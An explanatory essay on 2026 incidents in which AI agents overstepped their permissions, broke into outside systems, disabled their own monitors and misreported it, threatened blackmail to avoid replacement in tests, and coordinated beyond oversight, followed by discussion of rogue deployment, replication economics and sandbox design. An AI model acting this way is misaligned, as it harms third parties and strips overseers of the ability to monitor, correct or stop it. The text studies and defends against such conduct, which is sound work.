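As far as anyone knows, autonomous agents have not caused a disaster. They have broken into company and government computers, deleted people's files and spent a stranger's money, usually during bounded tasks that nobody expected to be dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, broke out of a test or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To cause a catastrophe, agents would have to do several things that none has done so far.

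### OpenAI's published cases

In September 2026, OpenAI set up a scheme for publishing reports of its agents' misconduct. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports. By 16 October the list had grown to 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents dated from May and June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public.

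On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to finish a test. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent some of the money. In its written reasoning, it considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have found the wallet. OpenAI learned of the payment in September.

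In another June case, which OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its first request. It questioned several times whether this was ethical but continued. The AI model grading its work did not consistently object, and it marked some of the answers correct. Grades can affect what a model learns, so failing to penalise a break-in may make the model more likely to attempt another. In a third case, also rated critical, a model that was only supposed to look up public data changed an organisation's internal systems.

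In the first two cases, the agent recognised the ethical problem but found reasons to dismiss it, much as Claude Opus 5 did with price-fixing in Vending-Bench. Teaching these agents the rules more thoroughly would probably not have helped, because they already knew them.

The 19 cases are a poor basis for estimating how common such conduct is. OpenAI found the Medicare breach described below by searching the records of billions of runs, so serious misconduct may be very rare. But a search finds only what its designers thought to look for, and a company that searches carefully will seem to have worse agents than one that doesn't search.

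### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case began with a request to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the Australian government. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

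The direct damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. The agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server.

The delay in disclosing the breach was more worrying. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email and three months after the breach. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been affected, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

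An agent trying to do damage would have had those three months to act without interference. This agent had a narrow research question and stopped when it had an answer, but one with a standing goal might have found a reason to go back.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

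Each agent had the bounded task of solving one security problem. The test contained 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the tasks may have no known solution. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes much of the trouble, here and in similar incidents at Anthropic, to small operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible.

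The case is therefore better evidence about persistence than about standing goals. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating. They continued the break-in, in some cases for days, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer.

A standing goal might make this kind of fixation less likely. If the online shop's agent can't place an advertisement, it can look for a cheaper supplier, whereas an agent with one impossible problem has nothing else to work on. But Saul, the agent that ran GutCheck, had alternatives and still sent spam. An agent with a standing goal also never reaches a point where it can report failure and stop.

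OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also isolated its test environments more strictly. It extended its automatic monitoring, which examines a model's actions and written reasoning, to all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the work.

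This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. That is a heavy burden for a company short of computing power, though small compared with the harm of a break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company now knows what kind of behaviour to look for.

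OpenAI is also changing its training rewards, so a model can now earn credit for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the cause of the July incident more directly than a stronger barrier would, because an agent that gives up when a task is broken has much less reason to test the barrier.

The damage also spread beyond Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Two days later, another Fortune article (2026) linked the agents to a dozen more websites. They appear to have requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, exposing someone's access key in a public log.

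### Agents that switched off their monitors

AI agents have disabled monitoring while carrying out other tasks. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent repairing a testing system at OpenAI turned off the automatic alerts to the company's security team. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) explains that the agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts too. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, had removed a program's monitor while moving the program, so that the code would match an example the agent was copying. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

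OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents followed routine instructions too eagerly, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

The innocent explanation is plausible, because an agent told to make two programs match might delete a monitor for the same reason it deletes an unused menu, and agents often misreport their own work. Researchers could test this by comparing how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other parts of a program that matter just as little to the task. If agents remove monitors more often, carelessness doesn't fully explain it. OpenAI is building tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, but even an accidental removal leaves the owner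 without the monitor.

### Harm from personal agents

People who run agents on their own computers have suffered smaller, more ordinary losses. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to find his desktop computer on a network and connect to it. The agent did so, then started updating the computer's software unasked and left the computer unusable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists this as an early example of harm from an agent's use of tools.

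Two years later, more capable models were still making the same kind of mistake. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collects complaints from developers who found that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and sometimes whole databases, without authorisation. OpenAI had warned of such risks.

The OpenClaw agent that lost an instruction and began deleting its user's emails belonged to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue used a phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until Yue reached the computer it was running on.

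In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post attacking his character and motives. Its owner later said anonymously that the agent was supposed to find and fix problems in scientific software, and that it had worked with little supervision. That assignment was close to a standing goal. The harm fell on someone who had never agreed to deal with the agent. Shambaugh was able to respond publicly, but someone with fewer readers or a damaging secret might have had a harder time.

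### The blackmail experiment

Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic had tested whether a model would deliberately harm the people it worked for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), its researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known version, the model's goal was to promote American industry. It read that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

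Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Either the planned replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to make some models resort to blackmail, but the models almost never did so when the researchers removed both. An explicit instruction not to use personal information in this way reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

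The experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations that a model can try to prevent its own replacement. But the researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being replaced, and real inboxes rarely contain both a shutdown notice and evidence of an affair. Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 7% when it stated that it was in a test.

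Anthropic later reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and the Claude models after it never used blackmail in this test. That is progress, but the scenario was famous by then, and a model that recognises it may behave better than it otherwise would. The incidents of 2026 also had little in common with the test, because the agents broke rules to finish their work rather than blackmailing anyone to stay switched on.

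### Could agents run without permission?

The first route to catastrophe begins with a rogue deployment, in which copies of an AI system run without authorisation and outside their developer's oversight. In its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), METR assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start one. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

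According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had both the ability and a motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR reached the first conclusion partly because agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors caught many harmful actions, but the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Had the monitors also been reading the researcher's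 notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. Today, companies can often read a model's equivalent of those notes, so an agent would find it much harder to do what the researcher did.

The July incident came two months later and fits both parts of METR's conclusion. The agents re-established their means of communication by 8 July, but OpenAI's security team did not begin to understand what was happening until an alert on 19 July. OpenAI could stop the runs once people started investigating. Much of the agents' work was unauthorised, and nobody stopped it for 11 days, but this was not a complete rogue deployment because the agents were working inside tests that OpenAI had started.

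Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident for METR, was more alarmed. Globaia quotes Cotra as saying the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with taking over the AI company. Cotra compared it with the simpler cheating of six months earlier and warned, in Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, that another jump of the same size could be very dangerous. The percentage is only an impression, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those the agents completed. Still, Cotra had read the agents' unredacted reasoning, which few critics of the estimate have done.

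In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in its own models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it noted that the evidence might still support "very low".

### How a rogue deployment might grow

A rogue deployment inside a company can use the company's computers, but only until the company finds it and shuts it down. To keep running after that, the agents would need a copy of the model's weights (the very large file of numbers that makes the model work) and somewhere else to run it. They would then have to pay for computers with money they had earned or stolen.

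Whether such a group grew would depend mainly on whether each copy earned more than it cost to run. Suppose ten copies escape, each costs $100 a day, and they spend everything they earn on running more copies.

| Daily income per copy | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| $90 | None |
| $100 | 10 |
| $110 | About 170 |
| $120 | About 2,400 |

At $110, the number of copies after n days is 10 × 1.1ⁿ, so it doubles about once a week. The figures are invented, and real growth would slow down as the copies competed for the same customers or victims. But the example shows how a small improvement in earning ability could turn a nuisance that loses a little money and soon disappears into an agent that spreads.

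Agents earning money honestly are probably still below this threshold. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' November trial lost money, even before the cost of running the models. Crime may be more profitable. In METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes discuss email fraud as one possible source of income and find no decisive barrier that would keep capable rogue agents from multiplying to a large scale.

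To cause a catastrophe, even thousands of copies would need a way to do severe damage, such as disabling essential services or helping somebody make a weapon, and enough time to do it before governments and computer companies cut them off. Their numbers alone would not be enough, just as a criminal gang can have thousands of members and still lose to the police.

People could also start such a group on purpose. Defense One quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who expects that a model as capable as the one behind the July break-in will become freely available without safeguards, and that criminals will tell it to make money by any means. That is a standing goal, and the model would not have to be misaligned to pursue it, because it would be doing what its user asked.

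### Many copies acting together

The same model can run as thousands of copies at once. The copies share the same knowledge, work at any hour and can pass on a discovery in seconds, so they can cooperate in ways that people usually can't. They might complete a plan that no single copy has the time or access to carry out.

For this to end in catastrophe, many copies would need to have compatible goals, find a way to communicate, and avoid detection together. The July agents achieved more of this than most people expected. They divided up the work, traded expertise and asked each other for help. Some abandoned their own tasks to help the group.

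The agents did not all work together, however. According to OpenAI, they got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some looked at what the others were doing, judged it unethical and left. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent recognised that it had no authorisation to attack a real company and hesitated, then went ahead when another agent, which had no power to authorise the attack, told it to go.

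Large numbers should also make a group easier to detect. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. The chance could be lower if the agents are not independent, since copies of one model might all learn the same way to avoid a monitor. People may also fail to respond adequately to an alarm. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, six weeks before the break-in began, but the people who later dealt with the problem did not understand how serious it was.

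### A slow transfer of decisions

People could also lose control without any break-in. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to pay attention to what people wanted.

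The online shop is a small example. In the first month, the owner approves each supplier. By the third year, the agent has chosen all the suppliers, negotiated contracts with their own agents and written the software that runs the warehouse. The owner can still legally switch it off, but no person knows how the shop works, and the shop would lose its customers to a rival that kept its agent. The owner therefore leaves the agent running, even after starting to dislike what the shop sells.

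For the same thing to happen to a whole society, AI systems would have to replace people in nearly all important work, including governing and making culture. Anyone who kept people in charge would have to lose out to competitors who didn't. People would also have to fail to agree on limits until they no longer had the money, skills or political influence to impose them. None of this requires an AI system to deceive anyone or escape, so OpenAI's monitors would not detect it.

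That is also the argument's main weakness. If AI systems do what their owners ask, the owners can ask them to explain the business, train a human manager or plan how to return control to people. Voters could demand that people keep certain jobs, as many countries already do for judges. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this influence might weaken as people mattered less to the economy. The process they describe is plausible, but nobody knows how quickly it would happen or at what point it would become irreversible.

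### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet. It may transform society, but they expect this to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of a new invention.

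They separate a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can affect. More capable models don't automatically gain power, and people can decide how much to give them. They don't expect a company to put a system in charge of anything important before it has proved reliable in less important work. An AI that misunderstood "make paperclips" badly enough to threaten the world would have failed at simpler jobs long before. They also doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at predicting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and human stubbornness limit what any intelligence can do. The recent results in mathematics don't refute this, because proofs don't depend on chance or on how people behave.

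Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on ordinary controls, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, rather than try to make every model perfectly aligned. They also want societies to become more resilient, so that a failure or an attack does less damage. This advice suits a world in which criminals can download capable models, because no developer's safeguards can protect everybody there.

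In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people adopt AI much faster and more carelessly than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, including in medicine, law and government. They also expect AI companies to automate their own research. If that worked, progress could speed up inside a few companies even before hospitals or banks reorganised.

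The evidence on automated research is mixed. METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies, but Kapoor and his colleagues found in July 2026 that agents still did poorly when they had to choose a direction and judge the results.

Narayanan and Kapoor stressed in a September 2025 follow-up that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. Two months later, they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI companies losing control of their systems within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that current AI systems should not control critical systems or make important decisions on their own. They still disagreed about how soon much more capable AI would arrive and how well people would cope with it.

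The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Ordinary controls would probably have stopped the July break-in. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get could reduce its models' tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in control. But critics who expect even expert companies to be careless can point out that OpenAI ran the test without those controls, although it had built them and knew it was testing models' ability to attack computers.

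The Medicare breach is harder to reconcile with the "normal technology" view. The Australian government had not given the agent any power, gradually or otherwise, and had no chance to test it on less important work. The agent took access from an organisation that did not know the agent existed. Limits on an agent's permissions protect people only if the agent complies with those limits or cannot get around them.

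Most technologies have become safer through accidents. Engineers investigated boiler explosions and plane crashes, then changed the designs. OpenAI's changes after July follow the same pattern, which could keep working as long as people notice the accidents and can recover from them. Cotra doubts that the next accident will be as easy to notice, because the July agents were not trying very hard to hide.

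## What does a sandbox protect against, and where does its protection end?

A sandbox can limit the damage from an accident even if nobody notices the accident at first. This protection does not depend on the agent being honest or careful, because the limits are outside the agent and apply to whatever it tries to do. An agent that has only a copy of a shop's files can delete only the copy. But the limits may have gaps, and an agent can do harm without breaking any of them.

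### The confinement problem

Computer scientists worked on containing programs long before capable AI systems existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A shop owner does this when giving a tax program a year of accounts. Engineers already knew how to keep such a program from reading files without permission, but it was harder to stop it from passing on data it was allowed to read. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Unlike wrong answers, which the customer can complain about, a leak usually leaves no sign.

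Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places where a program can leave information for another program to collect, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce, such as its bill. If the bill can be any of 1,024 amounts, the choice of amount can carry ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Covert channels are side effects that nobody designed to carry information, such as how busy the program keeps a shared computer.

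Lampson called the obvious solution, total isolation, "quite impractical", since the confined program could not call any other program and even innocent requests to the operating system can leak something. He proposed weaker rules. Any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The customer should also control what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, for example by calculating the bill from a published price list, so that the service can only accept or refuse the job.

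Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system. If blocking a covert channel was too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information could pass through it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

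An AI agent with a standing goal is harder to confine than Lampson's program. Lampson wanted to stop a program from leaking data, but an agent can also spend money and make promises, so its sandbox has to limit actions as well as information. Lampson's rules also first require that a confined program remember nothing between runs. An agent cannot run a shop for six months without memory between runs, because it depends on its notes.

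### The layers of a sandbox

Modern sandboxes combine several kinds of limit. The outermost is often a separate machine, either a spare computer or a virtual machine (a program that imitates a whole computer). It limits damage to equipment and software. The developers who lost files and databases to GPT-5.6 would have lost only copies if they had run it on a virtual machine with no access to the originals.

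Inside the machine, the owner can choose which files the agent may read and which it may change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox of this kind for the commands it runs. The operating system enforces the limits, which also apply to any programs those commands start. But Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that the agent's file tools and its connections to outside services run outside this sandbox, so switching it on does not cover the whole agent.

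Network limits control which addresses the agent can reach, and therefore where it can send data. The strictest limits block all internet access. A common compromise is to allow only a list of approved sites, but the agent can still send data to those sites. For example, if an approved site publishes messages from visitors, the agent can publish data there too.

A credential is a password or digital key, and a narrow one limits what the agent can do after it reaches a service. The shop's agent, for example, might have one that lets it read orders but not issue refunds. Credentials should also expire. After the July break-in, OpenAI cut back "standing privileges", which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them.

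A spending cap limits direct financial loss if a bank or card company enforces it. An instruction to spend no more than $50 is much weaker, because the agent may forget it or find a reason to ignore it. The period of the cap also matters, since $50 a day allows $18,250 a year.

An off switch limits how long harm can continue. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the central system fails. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the switch acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. The delay occurs because those computers briefly store their permission to continue, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

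The switch's 35-second delay is short for one agent running a shop. But OpenAI has also had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If 10,000 agents each acted once every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions before the switch took effect.

People usually take much longer to decide to use the switch. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside service. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected the contact within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work until two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

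Several layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. If each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if the same administrator's password controls both, anyone who obtains it can get through both, and the second layer adds almost no protection. OpenAI says it has redesigned its network controls so that compromising one program or service is not enough to reach the internet.

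### A simulated world or an isolated workspace

"Sandbox" can mean a simulated world for testing an agent or an isolated workspace where an agent does real work. In a simulation, the owner wants evidence about the agent, so it makes sense to give the agent generous permissions and see whether it abuses them. Vending-Bench works this way. In an isolated workspace, such as the cloud computer that comes with each of OpenAI's dots, the owner wants useful work and has something to lose, so the permissions should be narrower.

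Developers can seal a simulated world almost completely, because they only need a record of what the agent did. A workspace needs some connection to the outside world so that the agent's work can be used. For example, an advertisement has to be published to bring in customers.

A simulated environment with access to the real world can be especially dangerous, because an agent may be allowed to attack things in the test that it must never attack outside. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a computer-security test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and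 reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

### The online shop in a sandbox

Suppose the owner of the online shop, which has 800 customers, has tried the agent in a simulation and now wants it to do real work. The owner reviews its work once a week and gives it the limits below.

| Resource | Limit | Worst loss the limit allows | Harm still possible through permitted channels |
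|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A prepaid card that holds $500 a month, with no access to the shop's bank account | $500 a month | Buying fake reviews or misleading advertisements |
| Data | A read-only copy of customers' orders and email addresses, without card numbers | All 800 records become public | Using a customer's past orders to pressure them, or revealing them to someone else |
| Contacts | 40 emails a day, only to existing customers and two suppliers | 280 harmful emails between weekly reviews | Deceiving customers about products or delivery, or agreeing to a bad contract |
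| Computing power | One rented server at $5 a day, with no ability to rent more | About $150 a month | Running programs that the owner did not ask for, including some that continue after the owner pauses the agent |

The limits on money and computing power work well. If the agent wasted everything the limits allow, it would cost the owner $650 a month, so the owner's $10,000 would last 15 months. Without limits, the agent could lose the whole amount in an afternoon. The data limit protects less, because nobody can make a leaked address private again, but it keeps card numbers out of the agent's reach.

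The limit on contacts counts emails regardless of their content. Suppose the agent offers candles at half price. Each candle costs the shop $12 and normally sells for $20, so the shop would lose $2 on each one. If the agent emailed 280 customers in a week and each bought ten candles, the shop would lose 280 × 10 × $2 = $5,600. This is more than 11 times what the agent can spend in a month, even though the agent would have spent nothing.

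Some emails could do much worse damage. A customer might ask whether a candle is safe to leave burning overnight, and the agent, trying to make a sale, might say yes. If the candle then started a house fire, a spending cap would not limit the damage. The agent might also promise a supplier that the shop will buy $20,000 of wax. The owner may be able to argue that the promise is not binding, but doing so would take time and money.

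Incoming emails also carry risks. A stranger could pretend to be the owner and ask for the customer list, or a customer could claim the owner had promised a refund. Claudius accepted an unproven claim about who ran its company, even though its sandbox was working as designed.

The owner could close most of this gap by writing 20 standard replies and letting the agent choose among them. This is close to Lampson's idea that the customer should control what goes into a legitimate channel. Each choice would carry only a little over four bits of information, and no reply would include a false safety claim unless the owner had written one. But the agent could no longer answer an unusual question or negotiate with a supplier, which were good reasons to use a capable model.

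### Every opening has a cost

An agent in a completely sealed sandbox could write a plan for the shop, but the plan would stay there until somebody took it out. Access to the sales records would improve the plan, web access would let the agent compare suppliers, and an email account would let it place orders. Each of these openings makes the agent more useful but also gives it another way to cause harm.

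Openings in a sandbox can also be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can send the records to a stranger, which neither permission alone would allow. An owner who connects ten apps creates 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and most will be harmless, but few owners would check them all.

Owners tend to accept more openings in a sandbox as agents improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. That access is now routine, and Anthropic's developers get more done as a result. The company says better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do has grown with the agents' abilities.

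These two trends can leave the owner worse off even if failures become rare. Suppose the chance of a serious failure in a year falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the possible loss rises from $10,000 to $1 million. The expected annual loss then rises from $100 to $1,000. The access may still be worth it if the agent's work has become much more valuable, but the lower failure rate alone is not enough to justify it.

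An agent that works for longer also has more time to find weaknesses in its sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company made limited internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks. The model sometimes persisted where earlier models would have given up, until it found a weakness in its environment. OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, so it suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. Persistence also makes such a model good at hard problems, so a developer cannot simply train that persistence away.

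### What AI companies do

Strong models have found gaps in containment at several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These companies now treat a sandbox as one of several protections.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes four protections. Alignment is training a model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing limits what it can reach, blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring looks for anything that the others miss. How much OpenAI relies on each depends on who is using the model, as 日本時事新聞 summarises:

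| Use | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments, without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In employees' everyday work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External use | With customers and organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI isolates its models most strictly during research because it does not think that alignment alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm. A model in training has not finished its safety training and may take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Researchers may also combine far more agents than any customer would. OpenAI puts each job in a sandbox, separates it from the underlying computer with a virtual machine, and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It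 also has teams of its strongest models continually attack these barriers so that staff can repair any weaknesses. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and automatically stops the work.

OpenAI reports that these measures have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Immediately after the July break-in, it paused research use of its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart, and many were still waiting in mid-August.

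Much of this isolation disappears when employees start using a model at work, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Before employees can use the model, it must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Employees who use Codex normally have to run it with a checker that returns risky-looking actions to them for a decision, and monitoring focuses particularly on confidential data leaving the company.

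When OpenAI releases models to customers, it adds outside testing for the most capable ones and looks for misuse after it happens, including patterns across several accounts. It cannot decide what every customer connects to a model, so a shop owner benefits from OpenAI's training and filters but has to set most of the limits on the shop's own money, data and contacts.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company added real-time monitoring, strengthened its sandboxes and introduced stricter controls on training after Claude agents reached live computer systems during tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also proposes combining training with monitoring and access controls, which would reduce the harm a model could do if alignment failed. This is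 a research plan rather than an account of the company's daily practice, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's approach.

### A sandbox for a whole economy

So far each sandbox has held the agents of one owner or company. If millions of agents trade with one another, they may cause a crisis together even if each stays within its own limits. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a boundary around the markets where agents trade.

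Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents do business with each other. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and it can be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside it affect the human economy. The researchers expect that, without a deliberate effort, the agent economy will be accidental and highly permeable, so that agents in effect simply join the existing economy.

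One worry is that agents could trade faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents. If agents negotiated contracts, wages and supplies at the same speed, a similar failure could spread to ordinary businesses before anyone intervened.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency. If two personal assistants were trying to book the same hotel room, one could pay the other in this currency to give way. People or regulators would control its exchange for ordinary money. The shop's owner might convert $200 a month into agent credits. If the credits lost 90% of their value in a crash, the owner would lose $180, but the crash wouldn't affect the shop's bank account.

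The same trade-off applies here. Tomašev and colleagues accept that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. The shop's agent might pay for wax in credits, but somebody must still deliver the wax. If the crash bankrupted the supplier, the shop would have no candles to sell, even though the owner had lost only $180 directly. A separate currency would therefore do more to slow the spread of financial losses than to protect deliveries.

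The boundary would also be hard to introduce, because it works only if most businesses use it, and each has a reason to let its agents trade directly in dollars if that is faster. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this as a collective action problem that no single company can solve. Nor would a separate currency make trade within it fair. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so people who could afford the best agents might do better still. The proposal is most useful as a warning that limiting individual agents does not limit the market as a whole.

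### Boxing a much more capable AI

Most of the limits above assume that the agent is not much better at finding gaps than its owner is at closing them. Researchers have long debated what would happen if it were, and they usually call keeping such an AI in a sealed environment "boxing".

In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confinement was intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner would have more than 11 days to think for each second of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, over several years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

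*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The oracle's answers are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. If people build a machine from an oracle's design without fully understanding the design, the oracle has affected the outside world without breaking any barrier.

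Bostrom later suggested asking several slightly different oracles the same question and showing people the answer only if they all agreed. This could catch an error or a lie that only one of them produced. It would be less useful if the oracles shared a weakness.

A person who can open the box is another weak point. In 2002, Yudkowsky began a series of games in which he played an AI in a box and a volunteer played its guard, who only had to keep refusing to release it. Yudkowsky persuaded the first two guards to let him out. In three later games, with thousands of dollars at stake, he won once and lost twice. Because there were only five games and he has kept the conversations private, we can infer little about how often a real guard would give in. But some people who were confident of refusing did change their minds after a conversation with another human.

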